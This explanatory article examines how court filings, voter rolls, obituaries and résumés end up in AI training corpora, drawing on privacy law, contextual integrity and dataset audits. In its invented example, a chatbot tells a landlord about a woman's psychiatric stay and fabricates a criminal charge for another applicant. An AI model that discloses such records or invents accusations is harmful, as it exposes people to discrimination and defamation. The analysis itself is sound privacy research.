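# Public but Sensitive Records in AI Training Data: Court Filings, Arrest Records, Obituaries and Forum Posts

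## How a record can be public and still private

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which learn from a very large body of text called a pretraining corpus. Developers gather most of this text from the open web, which includes court filings, arrest reports, obituaries and posts on support forums. Many of these are sensitive public records, documents that anyone may lawfully read and that reveal intimate or damaging facts about an identifiable person. Lawyers and philosophers were debating such records well before chatbots existed, mostly because courts were putting their files online, and most of the concepts for discussing their use in training data come from that debate.

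### From a courthouse to a chatbot

In an invented but ordinary case from 2004, Paul Veldt files for divorce from Nora Veldt in a mid-sized American county and asks for custody of their six-year-old son. Paul alleges that Nora drinks. Nora denies it under oath, explains that she spent three weeks in the hospital with depression after a stillbirth, and attaches a statement of her salary and savings. None of this is unusual for a court file. The Virtual Chase's *The Making of a Public Records Researcher* advises anyone looking for a person's assets to try recent divorce filings, and lists medical treatment and income among the things that civil filings can reveal. Nora could not easily have withheld these details, because people who deal with courts and agencies mostly have no choice about handing over personal information, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Public Records on the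 Internet*.

Nora wins custody. Paul appeals and loses, and the appeals court's opinion repeats the allegation and the hospital stay, with names. Redaction rules remove a few identifiers, such as account numbers, but not the events themselves. The paper file goes into a back room. A stranger can read it by driving to the courthouse and asking a clerk, but almost nobody does.

Some years later the county scans its old files and opens a web portal. A free case-law site republishes the opinion on a page whose title includes the name Veldt. A crawler, a program that follows links and saves the pages it reaches, copies that page. An AI developer buys or downloads the crawled pages, removes spam and duplicates, and keeps the opinion because it is clean, grammatical English.

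Pretraining then processes the opinion one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (Brown, Lee and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model as learning how probable each token is given the text around it. At each position, a chatbot's model computes a probability for every token that could come next, and the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. In symbols, training lowers the sum of −log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) over the whole corpus. Most of what the weights retain from the opinion is general, such as how custody opinions usually run, and the finished model doesn't store a copy of the opinion as a file. But training can also lower the sum by making an exact sentence about Nora Veldt's hospital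 stay more probable, and a model that can then reproduce that sentence has memorized it.

In 2026 a landlord with two applicants for an apartment types Nora's name into a chatbot and asks what there is to know. The answer mentions a psychiatric admission and an accusation of drinking, which reached the chatbot through a series of copies, each made from a document that anyone was free to read.

### Practical obscurity

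The back room protected Nora, although nobody had designed it to. American lawyers call this protection "practical obscurity", meaning that a public record is partly safe because finding it takes effort. The U.S. Supreme Court gave the idea legal force in 1989 in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press*.

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone request records from federal agencies. A CBS correspondent and the Reporters Committee, a press-freedom group, used it to ask the FBI for the criminal histories, or rap sheets, of four members of the Medico family. A state crime commission had described the family's company as dominated by organized crime. The FBI released three of the rap sheets after their subjects died. It refused to release anything on the fourth man, Charles Medico, even though the requesters wanted only entries that were already public record.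 An appeals court sided with the requesters, reasoning that a person has at most a minimal privacy interest in facts in public files.

The justices reversed that ruling unanimously. Justice Stevens, writing for the Court, contrasted a diligent search of courthouses, county archives and police stations around the country with "a computerized summary located in a single clearinghouse of information". Gathering the same facts in one place changes what a reader can do with them. Stevens pointed out that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries while leaving the underlying arrests and convictions public. He also treated the lawsuit as evidence that the summary was not freely available, since otherwise nobody would have needed the Act to get it.

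Part of Stevens's reasoning applies almost unchanged to chatbots. Under the Act the requester's identity doesn't matter, so whatever the FBI gave a reporter it would also have to give anyone deciding whether to hire Medico, lend him money or rent him a house. Similarly, a chatbot that answers everyone would tell Nora's landlord whatever it would tell a reporter.

Justice Blackmun, joined by Justice Brennan, agreed with the result but not with the majority's flat rule that rap sheets on private citizens are always exempt. Blackmun imagined a candidate for Congress whose rap sheet shows a five-year-old conviction for tax fraud, which voters surely may know about. The example is a good one, and it poses a problem for any rule based only on the type of document.

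The decision also applies more narrowly than its language suggests, because it interprets one exemption in a statute about federal agencies. Stevens set constitutional and tort claims aside in a footnote, and in another he acknowledged that someone who takes facts from a public record may be privileged to publish them. The ruling doesn't stop a case-law site from republishing the Veldt opinion or a developer from training on it. Private companies have since built the clearinghouse. In 2004, The Virtual Chase cited an estimate that 65% of public records were offline, but LexisNexis' *New Records Daily* advertises a single search over more than 81 billion public records from over 10,000 sources.

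Court administrators never agreed that obscurity was worth keeping. In 2002 their national conference published guidelines, quoted by Courthouse News, that called for the same access online as at the courthouse. The National Center for State Courts (NCSC 2017) strongly rejected obscurity as a strategy, though it acknowledged that some members of its own focus group disagreed. Obscurity favors readers with spare time and money, who can more easily travel to a courthouse and deal with clerks. NEFAC's *Online Access to State Court Records* adds that reporters short of both shouldn't have to wait at a counter to hold judges accountable. By 2019 the administrators' conference sounded more cautious. COSCA's *Court Data* (2019) treats court records as public with limited exceptions but asks courts to weigh individual privacy when they release case data.

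Bailey and Burkell, writing in the *Ottawa Law Review*, propose deliberately restoring some of the friction. They would keep law and legal reasoning open and slow down access only to personal information about parties and witnesses, which in their view does little for transparency or access to justice. Their proposal would keep the custody reasoning in the Veldt opinion easy to find while making Nora's name harder to find.

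### Contextual integrity

Practical obscurity describes how much effort it takes to find a record, but it gives no way to tell which obstacles are worth preserving and which only result from poor filing. Most researchers now approach this question with a theory from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum. Her paper *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004) tied privacy to the norms of the setting in which people share information, so a flow of information can be wrong even when every fact in it is already public.

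*Respecting Context to Protect Privacy* (Nissenbaum, 2015) gives the fuller statement. Social life divides into contexts such as healthcare, schooling and the courts, each with its own roles, purposes and norms about who tells what to whom. Five parameters describe any flow of information: the subject, the sender, the recipient, the information type and the transmission principle, which is the terms on which information moves, for instance in confidence, for money, or because the law requires it. In Nissenbaum's example of a mortgage application, the applicant is the subject, the credit bureau is the sender, the bank is the recipient, the contents of the credit report are the information type, and the transmission principle is that the applicant signed a waiver. Changing any one parameter can turn an acceptable flow into a violation. The same five parameters are applied to Nora's case below.

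| Parameter | Divorce court, 2004 | Chatbot answer, 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Subject | Nora, as a parent in a custody dispute | Nora, as an applicant for an apartment |
| Sender | Nora under oath, then the court and its clerk | A company with no role in the case |
| Recipient | The judge, Paul, the lawyers, a rare visitor | Anyone who types her name |
| Information type | Medical history, an allegation, income | The same |
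| Transmission principle | Compelled by law in order to decide the case, and open to inspection at the courthouse | On request, at once, for any reason |

The information type is the only row that doesn't change, and it's the row that a filter for sensitive words would examine. Nissenbaum argues that attempts to reduce privacy to one parameter, whether a list of sensitive topics or the subject's control over the data, are bound to fail. Martin and Nissenbaum (2015) support this with survey evidence in *Measuring Privacy*, where they found that how sensitive people judge information to be depends heavily on its context and use.

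A new flow of information can break a norm and still be acceptable, because many old norms only reflect what old technology could do. Nissenbaum's test compares the entrenched flow with the new one in three layers. The first covers interests, meaning who gains, who loses, and how power shifts between them. The second covers general moral and political values such as fairness, equal treatment and civil liberties. The third, which Nissenbaum regards as distinctive, covers the purposes of the particular context.

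In Nora's case, the first layer gives a mixed result. The landlord gains a free background check and Nora may lose an apartment, but lawyers and reporters also gain from opinions they can search. The new flow does badly on fairness, since Nora spoke under legal compulsion and has no way of knowing what the landlord read. The third layer concerns the purpose of family courts, which need full and honest evidence and need to work in public so that outsiders can judge the judges. If litigants expect a sworn account of depression to surface whenever someone looks them up, some will leave it out. The evidence for this effect is thin. The University of Washington's *How public should public records be* (2012) describes research suggesting that online access may make some people less willing to engage in public activities, but the records it mentions are campaign contributions and real estate transactions,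 not custody files. Still, the answer to the landlord fails the test, because a landlord's curiosity does nothing for the oversight of judges and so little offsets the risk to honest evidence.

The same opinion could pass the test in a different use. A student asks how courts weigh a parent's past illness in custody disputes, and the chatbot explains it well because its training corpus contained thousands of similar opinions. That flow serves the courts' purposes and reveals nothing about Nora. Hood and Nissenbaum (2013), in *Information Flows in Online Court Records*, wanted to build this kind of distinction into the records themselves by replacing the choice between "open" and "seal" with machine-readable tags that specify which parts are open, to whom and under what conditions. They were designing a trial on RECAP, a free archive of US federal court documents. To work in a pretraining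 corpus, such tags would have to survive the processing that normally reduces a page to plain text.

*Electronic Court Record Access* (2014) warns that contextual privacy threatens the neutrality of American open-records policy, which has been deliberate since the civil rights era. The two approaches do conflict, because Nissenbaum makes the recipient central while Stevens treated the requester's identity as irrelevant. An official who may ask why someone wants a file could also refuse people who would embarrass the court. Nissenbaum also expects the purposes of a context to settle conflicts between values, but doesn't say how much weight each value should get, so two careful people can apply the test to a harder case than Nora's and disagree.

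### Training only on text meant for the public

Brown and colleagues argue from contextual integrity that developers should train general models only on text that people explicitly produced for public use. They reject the defense, often made by developers, that a corpus contains only public data, because "publicly accessible does not mean public-intended". They say any tuning on private text should happen locally, for the one user it belongs to.

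The paper reaches this conclusion by ruling out the alternatives, and one of its examples is a divorce. Alice texts Bob that she is getting divorced. Bob asks her about custody of the kids, then tells Charlie. Deleting Alice's messages leaves the secret in Bob's, and even deleting their whole conversation leaves it in Bob's chat with Charlie. Data sanitization, the automatic removal of private details, works for items with a fixed format, such as Social Security numbers, but fails for a secret that can be phrased in many ways. One of the paper's reasons is out of date, because it says software can't connect a question about custody to a divorce, and current models do so easily. Its other reason holds up better. The text often doesn't contain the context, and then a human reader couldn't judge it either.

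Brown and colleagues also object to relying on differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one training record can change a model's behavior. It guarantees that adding or removing one record multiplies the probability of any training outcome by at most e^ε, where a small ε means strong protection. But the guarantee is for a single record, and a secret can appear in many. For k records, the bound loosens to e^(kε). With ε = 1, one record can change a probability by a factor of at most about 2.7. If Nora's hospital stay appears in the petition, her reply, the custody order, the appeal and a relative's forum post, the bound for all five is about 148. Brown and colleagues note that real leakage is usually well below such bounds, but the method's main appeal was that it guaranteed protection for individuals.

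They don't think consent would justify the practice either. Experts only partly understand the risks a user would be agreeing to, and a secret often belongs to several people, all of whom would have to agree. If Paul consented to the use of his own petition, he would expose Nora.

The proposal is harder to apply than the criticism because it is unclear whose intention counts when the appeals court wrote its opinion for publication but Nora wrote her statement for a judge. Brown and colleagues list subpoenaed emails among the texts that are public although their subjects never released them, which suggests that the subject's intention matters. They concede that sorting text this way is difficult. On a strict reading, developers would have to drop nearly every court opinion about a private person, including the law it contains.

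Brown and colleagues also apply the theory incompletely. They set out the five parameters and treat privacy as violated once information leaves its acceptable context, but they don't go on to the three-layer comparison. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position*, make this complaint about the wider field. They checked nine works that apply contextual integrity to language models, not including Brown and colleagues' paper, against four tenets: privacy is appropriate flow; appropriate flows follow norms; a flow needs all five parameters; and new flows that break norms go through Nissenbaum's test. Seven of the nine specified the five parameters. Only one treated privacy as appropriate flow, while the others treated it as a matter of leaked private data, data minimization or compliance with a rule. None worked from real norms or mentioned the test.

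The nine mostly used law or opinion surveys in place of norms. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu reject both as substitutes. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate that person's privacy, and patients may dislike the rule that doctors must report certain diseases even though it serves public health. The objection to law is decisive for sensitive public records, which are lawful to read by definition. A benchmark that scores a chatbot on legal compliance could give full marks to the answer the landlord received. The objection to surveys seems weaker. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu accept surveys as a starting point for deliberation by experts, officials and industry, but a developer with a release deadline needs some substitute for that deliberation, and they don't offer one.

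### Four routes to harm

The landlord's answer could have come about in several ways, and they call for different remedies.

One route is memorized recall, in which the model's weights store the sentence about the hospital stay and the landlord's question prompts the model to repeat it. Brown and colleagues mention a developer who had posted a name, address and phone number on the code-sharing site GitHub as contact details for other programmers. Researchers later extracted them from GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Models are especially prone to memorize atypical text, which puts people with unusual names or troubles at greater risk, though only measurement can show how likely a model is to reproduce any given court record. If the case-law site takes the opinion down at Nora's request, the weights don't change, so the model may still be able to reproduce the deleted page. Training only on text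 meant for the public would prevent this kind of disclosure.

It would do nothing about retrieval, in which the chatbot searches the web when asked a question, reads the case-law page and summarizes it. The model may never have seen Nora's name in training. Taking the page down or removing it from the search index does work here. The answer will probably also include a link, so the landlord has more reason to believe it and can read the rest of the opinion.

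Linkage can harm someone even when no single document would. Suppose the appeals court had printed only initials. An obituary for Nora's father names his daughter, his grandson and their town. On a support forum for bereaved parents, someone under a pseudonym describes a stillbirth, a hospital stay and a custody fight in the same county. Each text is harmless alone, or at least anonymous, but a model that combines them can attach Nora's name to the forum posts. Attaching a name to an anonymized or pseudonymous text is called re-identification. Stevens's point about compilations applies here too, although the FBI needed federal money and a staff to compile its files. A filter that inspects documents one by one will tend to miss this risk.

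Fabrication is a false statement about a person, presented as fact. The landlord's other applicant has never been to court, but a model that has learned from thousands of opinions how names, charges and dates go together can still produce a charge and a date for him, in the same tone it uses for real ones. True records can also lead to false statements, as when an answer repeats Paul's allegation without Nora's denial or merges two people who share a name. Stevens noted a similar problem with the FBI's rap sheets, which were sometimes wrong and sometimes contained information about other people with similar names. Contextual integrity is less useful here because no information about the second applicant has flowed anywhere, and his clean record doesn't protect him either. Even if a developer removed every court file from the corpus, the model could still invent an arrest, because the novels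 and newspapers in its training data also describe arrests.

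## Court filings as training text: the Pile of Law

A crawler found the court opinion about Nora Veldt by following links, but researchers also collect court text deliberately. Henderson, Krass and colleagues (2022) released *Pile of Law*, a dataset of about 256 gigabytes of English-language legal and administrative text from 35 sources. They used it to study whether AI developers could adopt the privacy rules that courts already follow. Those rules are a sensible minimum for training data, but they would have left nearly all the information about Nora in place.

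### Inside the corpus

The Pile of Law holds roughly 10 million documents and 30 billion words. Judges' opinions take up about 79 gigabytes and other court filings about 70, together more than half of the collection. Judges write opinions to explain their decisions and usually include only the relevant facts. The other filings include the parties' briefs and exhibits, and an exhibit can be anything a party thinks will help its case, such as a therapist's letter or a year of bank statements. Henderson and colleagues took most of these filings from the RECAP archive, going back to 2018.

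Another 840,000 documents are decisions of the Board of Veterans' Appeals, most of which depend on how disabled a veteran is or whether military service caused the disability. The rest of the dataset ranges from credit card agreements to George Washington's letters, and includes about 147,000 threads from two Reddit forums, mostly requests for legal advice.

Henderson and colleagues hoped that open legal text would lead to tools for people who can't afford lawyers, but the early results were modest. A model they trained on a 30-gigabyte sample scored 75.0 on CaseHOLD, a test of matching a cited case to its holding. A general model of the same size scored 71.3, and a smaller model trained only on case law scored 78.5. All three are much smaller than current chatbots, so the comparison is weak evidence about what court text adds to a chatbot.

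Henderson and colleagues also read the papers behind five major pretraining efforts (CCNet, C4, GPT-3, Gopher and the Pile). None reported filtering for potentially sensitive information, though a developer could have filtered without reporting it. Henderson and colleagues define such information as information that could violate a person's privacy interests, so a lawyer's name and office number on a brief don't count, even though they identify someone. All five teams removed duplicates, four screened for quality, and three tried to remove toxic material. The Pile, which already contained court opinions, excluded whole sources over racist or explicit content, but its team didn't assess how much private information the other sources held.

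### The rules courts already apply

For decades, courts and legislatures have argued, mostly in public, about what to publish. Henderson and colleagues think developers should start from the resulting rules instead of inventing their own.

In US federal courts, whoever files a document must cut Social Security and account numbers to the last four digits, birth dates to the year, and children's names to initials. In criminal cases, filers must also cut home addresses to the city and state. Clerks don't check filings for this, so a careless lawyer can put someone else's full number on the public docket. Adults' names stay in unless a judge agrees to further protection. A judge can seal a document, closing it to the public, or let a party appear as "Jane Doe", as judges generally do when someone alleges a sexual assault. Either step requires a request and a good reason, and Henderson and colleagues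 acknowledge that the standards are inconsistent and misused.

Other countries draw the line elsewhere. The table gives the position as Henderson and colleagues described it in 2022.

| Courts | Civil cases | Adult criminal cases | Juvenile criminal records |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US federal | Names and details public, identifiers cut | Names public, records almost never removed | Confidential |
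| Canada | Names and details usually public | Public, but open to suspension after a period of good behavior | Confidential |
| China | Names and details public, with exceptions such as mediated disputes | Names and details public since 2016 | Exempt from disclosure |
| Germany | Judgments omit all identifying details | Most records expunged automatically after a set time | No public access |

The rules also differ by type of case within one country. The US government keeps immigration and Social Security disability applications out of public view, and the Board of Veterans' Appeals publishes its decisions without veterans' names. The Labor Department's appeals board for injured federal workers stopped naming claimants online in August 2006, after some complained about how easily anyone could find their cases. The department stated that no law required the change.

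Henderson and colleagues advise developers to treat American court rules as a minimum, since the US leans furthest toward openness. They also reject the argument that information needs no protection if it is already public. For example, a federal litigant's birth date must be removed from a filing even if anyone could find it elsewhere.

The researchers applied this advice lightly to their own corpus. They ran software to check that no Social Security numbers remained, tried to keep search engines from indexing the data, and set up a way to request removal, normally after the original publisher has changed or withdrawn the document. They left names in because removing every name would damage the legal content. For example, a sentence about what Justice Warren wrote in *Brown* is useless if the names of the judge and the case are removed.

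They also argue that parties to federal lawsuits have ample notice that their names and case details will become public. That's fair for someone like Paul Veldt, who chose to sue, but Nora had notice only in the sense that she could foresee it.

### Learning the rules from court text

A programmer can easily write a rule to remove account numbers, but deciding when to remove a name takes judgment. Henderson and colleagues wanted to know whether a model could learn that judgment from cases where officials had already made the decision.

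The Board of Immigration Appeals publishes some decisions with the applicant's full name and others with initials. The researchers split the decisions into paragraphs, masked every reference to the applicant, and trained a small language model to predict from a paragraph alone whether the Board had used initials. Its F1 score was about 80%. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of flagged paragraphs that the Board really had pseudonymized, and recall, the share of pseudonymized paragraphs that the model flagged.)

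To see what the model had learned, the researchers took professional biographies from an unrelated dataset, removed names and pronouns, and added one sentence to each about the person's past. Sentences about seeking asylum or experiencing torture were more likely to make the model recommend a pseudonym than sentences about committing a crime. Federal regulations similarly restrict disclosure about asylum and torture claims but allow it in connection with criminal proceedings.

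This is the most convincing of the paper's privacy experiments because the researchers could check the model's behavior against written law. The model is still far from a usable filter. If precision and recall were both 80%, it would miss one in five of the paragraphs the Board had protected, and a single miss can reveal a name. Some of the words most strongly linked to pseudonyms were general legal vocabulary, which Henderson and colleagues interpret as a sign of remaining confounding.

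For civil lawsuits, the researchers tested whether a model had already learned from ordinary pretraining when pseudonyms are appropriate. They collected about 500 paragraphs in which a court had used "Jane Doe" or "Jane Roe", and made 100 variants of each sentence with names drawn according to their frequency in the 1990 census. They scored each version by hiding its words one at a time and adding up the log-probabilities the model gave them. The model pretrained on the Pile of Law ranked "Jane Doe" about 3 points higher than a standard model did.

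A model trained on court opinions might favor "Jane Doe" everywhere, so the researchers repeated the test on the biographies, where no pseudonym belongs. The legal model also slightly favored "Jane Doe" there, but not enough to explain the gap. A weakness of this control is that biographies don't read like court opinions, so the model may have learned only to associate "Jane Doe" with legal prose. Paragraphs about litigants whom courts had named would have been a harder test.

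The remaining experiment used a ready-made tool that removes the identifiers listed in HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Henderson and colleagues ran it on decisions by the Board of Veterans' Appeals and the Labor Department's board. HIPAA doesn't bind either board, although both handle injury claims. The tool found something to remove in virtually every decision. Dates appeared in 99% of them, and medical facilities in 96% of the veterans' decisions and all of the Labor ones. But about 26% of the Labor decisions named a physician, compared with 0.36% of the veterans' decisions. Henderson and colleagues suggest that this is because fraud by doctors is more common in workers' compensation, which gives the public more reason to know who the doctors are. They didn't test that explanation. Still, a gap that wide probably reflects a real difference in practice, and the tool would erase it by deleting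 physicians' names from both sets of decisions.

### What redaction leaves in

The appeals court's opinion in the invented Veldt case might contain a paragraph like this one:

> The mother delivered a stillborn daughter in the spring of 2003. By June she had stopped eating and sleeping, and her sister drove her to the county hospital, where she spent three weeks on the psychiatric ward. Her physician testified that she has since recovered and continues to take medication.

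The paragraph contains no Social Security number, account number, home address, living child's name or litigant's birth date, so rules like the federal ones would not require any redactions. Nora's name needs to appear only in the title of the case. If initials replaced it, the landlord's search would not find the case, but anyone who knows the family would still recognize her. If a careful editor cut the whole paragraph, nobody could tell why the court considered her a fit parent, and explaining that is the main reason to publish the opinion.

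Personal identifiers sometimes remain in public documents. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of widely used collections of scanned documents, describes Social Security numbers, birth dates and home addresses belonging to tobacco companies' employees, job applicants and correspondents. The documents became public through lawsuits these people took no part in, and machine-learning researchers then downloaded and mirrored them widely. The auditors released a cleaned version but did not disclose where the sensitive information was, because the originals are still online and a list would help people misuse it.

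A corpus also preserves a record as it stood on the day of copying. For *From Arraignment to Resolution*, Rosen and Culotta (2026) built a dataset of 2,533 criminal cases from the public records of one American city. They decided not to share it because a fixed copy would not reflect later expungements, the orders that take a case off the public record. Instead, they released their code and a synthetic dataset with the same structure. The removal requests that Henderson and colleagues accept address this problem less well, since they help only people who know they are in the corpus and don't affect copies that others have already downloaded.

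### The case for open records

Defenders of open records can accept all of this and still think that closing the files would be worse. A court can take away someone's child, home or freedom. Outsiders can check whether it does so fairly only by comparing many cases in detail, which requires the kind of compilation that Justice Stevens worried about.

Rosen and Culotta, for example, trained a model on clerks' notes and case data from 19,459 proceedings to predict what would happen next in each case, because volunteers who sit in on hearings can cover only a small share of them. The researchers could then change one fact about a defendant and see how the prediction changed. The number of prior cases affected the prediction most, and race affected it less. This doesn't rule out bias in the courts, because earlier arrests and charges can themselves reflect it, but researchers need the records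 to investigate the question.

Poorer litigants have the most to gain from free text. For *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026), researchers assembled 505 public briefs and 351 official directives to test search tools for New Jersey's public defenders. They anonymized the parties' details automatically, then read 25 paragraphs that the software had left unchanged and found no personal information, though a sample that small is compatible with a miss rate of up to about 11%. Closing the free collections would do little to stop a landlord's screening company, which can pay for a commercial database, but it would deprive a tenant's lawyer of a free source.

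American constitutional law strongly supports this side. In *Cox Broadcasting Corp. v. Cohn* (1975), a television reporter covered a prosecution over the rape and death of a 17-year-old in Georgia. He broadcast her name after reading it in the indictments, which a clerk let him see in the courtroom. Georgia law made it a crime to publish a rape victim's name, and her father sued for invasion of privacy. The Supreme Court sided with the broadcaster, holding that a state may not punish the accurate publication of a name taken from court records open to the public. If a state wants to protect someone's privacy, it has to keep the facts out of those records.

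In *Florida Star v. B.J.F.* (1989), a sheriff's department left a report with a rape victim's full name in its pressroom, where signs warned that such names were not public record. A trainee reporter copied it, and the newspaper printed the name against its own policy. The victim testified that a man then phoned and threatened to rape her again. A jury awarded her $100,000, but the Supreme Court reversed the verdict 6–3, about three months after it had kept Charles Medico's rap sheet private. The Court ruled that when a newspaper lawfully obtains truthful information about a matter of public significance, a state may punish publication only to further an interest of the highest order. The two decisions are consistent because the government can refuse to release a record, but has little control over what others do with it after releasing it.

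Neither case settles what a chatbot may tell a landlord. Both protect accurate statements, so they don't protect an answer that misstates the record. In *Florida Star* the Court also left open the possibility that a state could punish some truthful publication, and one tenant's old illness is hardly a matter of public significance.

State privacy laws also mostly leave public records alone. California's Consumer Privacy Act excludes information lawfully available from government records from its definition of personal information, and Virginia and other states have similar exemptions. A Californian in Nora's position couldn't use the Act to make a developer delete what it had taken from her court file. When California passed the Act in 2018, the exemption didn't apply if a business used a public record for a purpose incompatible with the government's purpose in keeping it, a condition close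 to contextual integrity. Legislators deleted that condition in 2019, before the Act took effect. Canada's federal privacy law, by contrast, still ties the reuse of court records to the purpose of the record.

The open-records position is a very strong argument for courts to publish and against states punishing people for repeating what courts publish, but it is a weaker defense of training on names. Some oversight needs names, as in Justice Blackmun's example of the candidate for Congress, but an audit of custody rulings doesn't require a chatbot that can look up Nora.

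### Newer corpora and fights over bulk copying

Since 2022, copyright has given developers another reason to want court text. American judges' opinions are in the public domain, so teams trying to avoid lawsuits from authors and publishers tend to use a lot of them. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) gathered eight terabytes of public-domain and openly licensed text for *The Common Pile v0.1*, including 6.7 million cases from the Caselaw Access Project and CourtListener, two free collections of court decisions. They trained two 7-billion-parameter models on a filtered version, and both performed about as well as models trained on unlicensed text with similar amounts of computation.

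Their privacy step replaces email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses with placeholders. It would leave the paragraph about the hospital unchanged, and it doesn't search for Social Security numbers or birth dates. Courts have removed many of those from recent documents, but the Caselaw Access Project goes back 365 years, and the federal redaction rules took effect only in 2007.

*The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) applied an even stricter copyright test to more than 132 million documents. Kandpal and colleagues describe the result as almost exclusively government text. Bommarito and colleagues identify copyright and contract as the most material and manageable legal risks for developers. Both teams present their work as a more ethical way to build models, and it is more ethical toward authors. But the people a judge writes about hold no copyright in the opinion,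 so a test based on licenses can't account for their interests.

They were also missing from Canada's main dispute over bulk copying. The Canadian Legal Information Institute (CanLII), a nonprofit funded by the country's law societies, publishes judgments free of charge. In November 2024 it sued Caseway AI, which sells a legal chatbot. Singh (2024), in *CanLII sues AI-based legal research platform for alleged data scraping*, reported CanLII's claim that Caseway had downloaded over 3.5 million records in breach of its copyright and terms of service. According to Stephens, in *Copyright, AI and the Legal Profession (Who Blinked?)*, Caseway denied in court that it had accessed CanLII's content and didn't argue that it was entitled to use it. Outside court, however, Caseway's chief executive called the law "a public resource" and said CanLII had no right to act as its gatekeeper (Vigier, *Alistair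 Vigier, the CEO of Caseway Defends His Company*).

The two sides settled on confidential terms, so no court ruled on who was right (So, *CanLII settles copyright infringement suit with AI legal assistant Caseway AI*, March 2026). Litigants still had a stake in the dispute, because a bulk copy of CanLII's judgments lacks a protection that the site provides. CanLII has long kept general search engines from indexing its judgments so that a search for a person's name doesn't bring up their divorce.

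The US federal courts charge 10 cents a page for records on PACER, their online system. PACER's *Temporary Fee Increase Effective Jan. 1, 2027* (2026) sets the price at 12 cents for five years to help pay for a new system, and waives fees for anyone whose fees total $40 or less in a quarter. In *PACER Fees Are Going Up 20%. They Should Be Going Away*, Reitman (2026) argues for free access on behalf of the Free Law Project, the nonprofit that runs CourtListener. A federal judge found that the courts had collected more than $920 million in PACER fees from fiscal year 2010 through 2016, and in March 2026 an appeals court upheld a $125 million settlement over excessive charges.

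Reitman also cites expert testimony from 2017 that serving all of PACER's data would cost about $227,000 a year, or 0.16% of its revenue. That figure leaves out the cost of building the replacement system, so it overstates how much revenue the courts could give up. Her better argument is that lawyers with wealthy clients can pass the fees on, while a legal aid group that tracks many cases can use up the fee waiver in one research session, because PACER charges for searches even when they find nothing.

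The fees make filings somewhat harder to get, as the drive to the courthouse once did, but they protect privacy poorly. PACER charges at most $3 for a single document, which won't deter a curious landlord. RECAP's software also saves copies of documents its users buy and makes them free to everyone, so a filing becomes available for training once a single RECAP user has bought it.

The U.S. Senate's *Open Courts Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in June and now before the Senate Judiciary Committee, would replace PACER and drop its fees for ordinary readers. EFF, a digital-rights group, supports the bill because it believes court records belong to the public. According to a summary by PolicyRisk, a legislation tracker, the courts would set short-term extra fees for users outside government who pay $25,000 or more in a quarter or use bulk-access tools. Charging for bulk copying but not for reading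 single files is closer to the selective friction that Bailey and Burkell propose than a flat price per page is. But researchers who audit the courts would also have to pay a bulk-access fee, and AI developers can afford it more easily than they can.

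## Obituaries, voter files and résumés in web crawls

The Pile of Law includes court records by design, but most training text comes from much broader web crawls, and often nobody checks what is in them. Developers are also reluctant to name their sources (King and Saade, 2026, *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*), so outsiders mostly audit the collections that researchers have released openly.

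### Voter files in C4

Many of these collections start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls the web and publishes the results. C4, the "Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus", is a single Common Crawl snapshot from April 2019 that Google filtered down to about 750 gigabytes, according to *Dated Data* (2024). Google trained its T5 models on C4, and Meta included it in the training data for its first LLaMA models.

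In April 2023 the Washington Post ranked the websites in C4 by how much text each had contributed, and published a tool for looking up any site. Two of the top 100 sites, coloradovoters.info (40th) and flvoters.com (73rd), were privately hosted copies of state voter rolls. The programmer Simon Willison found his own blog in 106,649th place, with 189,767 tokens, which he put at 0.0001% of the total (Willison, 2023).

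Protect Democracy's *How Federal Efforts to Access Voter Data Affect Our Privacy* (2025) explains that states maintain their own voter files, which are databases of registered voters. An entry typically gives a person's home address, age or birth date, often their party, and the elections they voted in, but not how they voted. States release the files so that campaigns can find voters and outsiders can check the rolls. When a website republishes the files for anyone to search, other people can use them too, such as a man looking for an ex-wife who moved away from him.

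C4's makers discarded pages that contained boilerplate, code or even one word from a list of obscene words, but they left in the voters' addresses. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) shows that the word list disproportionately removed text about minorities.

The Post's ranking is now mainly of historical interest, since developers have moved to much larger collections of text. It measured how much text each site supplied, not whether any model could reproduce a voter's address.

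### Identity documents and job applications in CommonPool

A more thorough audit followed two years later in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (Hong, Hutson and colleagues, 2025), which examined DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion captioned images drawn from Common Crawl snapshots from 2014 to 2022. Developers use such collections to train models that connect pictures with words, rather than text-only chatbots. But CommonPool comes from the same crawls, and much of what the auditors found was text, either in captions or in pictures of documents.

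Hong and colleagues downloaded a random 0.1% of the 12.8 billion captioned images, or 12.8 million samples. They ran Presidio, Microsoft's tool for detecting personal information, on the captions and on text extracted from the images. Presidio raised many false alarms, for instance by treating random strings of digits as account numbers, so the researchers used it only to find candidates, which they then checked by eye. They confirmed that the sample included credit cards with names and security codes, driver's licenses, passports, Social Security numbers and birth certificates.

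To find job applications, the researchers searched for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" and could still download 3,634 of the matching images. Of these, 805 were legible and didn't obviously describe an invented person. The researchers then looked for each applicant online and counted a document only if a LinkedIn profile or news story matched it on at least three details, such as a middle name, an employer and a graduation year. This left 168 documents. Scaling that up to the whole collection, with a margin for sampling error, gives between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of people who could be found online. The number of real résumés is probably several times higher, because the 805 legible ones would scale up to about 800,000, and many real applicants have no public profile.

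Some of the 168 résumés gave a religion, a disability, a criminal record or a government ID number. Others revealed facts about people besides the applicant, such as the birth dates of the applicant's children. Applicants may well have decided to tell employers these things, but they probably didn't choose the websites where the crawler found them. The most common hosts were image servers belonging to Bing, Pinterest and SlideShare, and 20 of the résumés appeared on more than one image-hosting site. Hong and colleagues traced one Social Security number to a social media account in its owner's name, but the copy in CommonPool came from a different site, so deleting the original post would not have kept the number out of the dataset.

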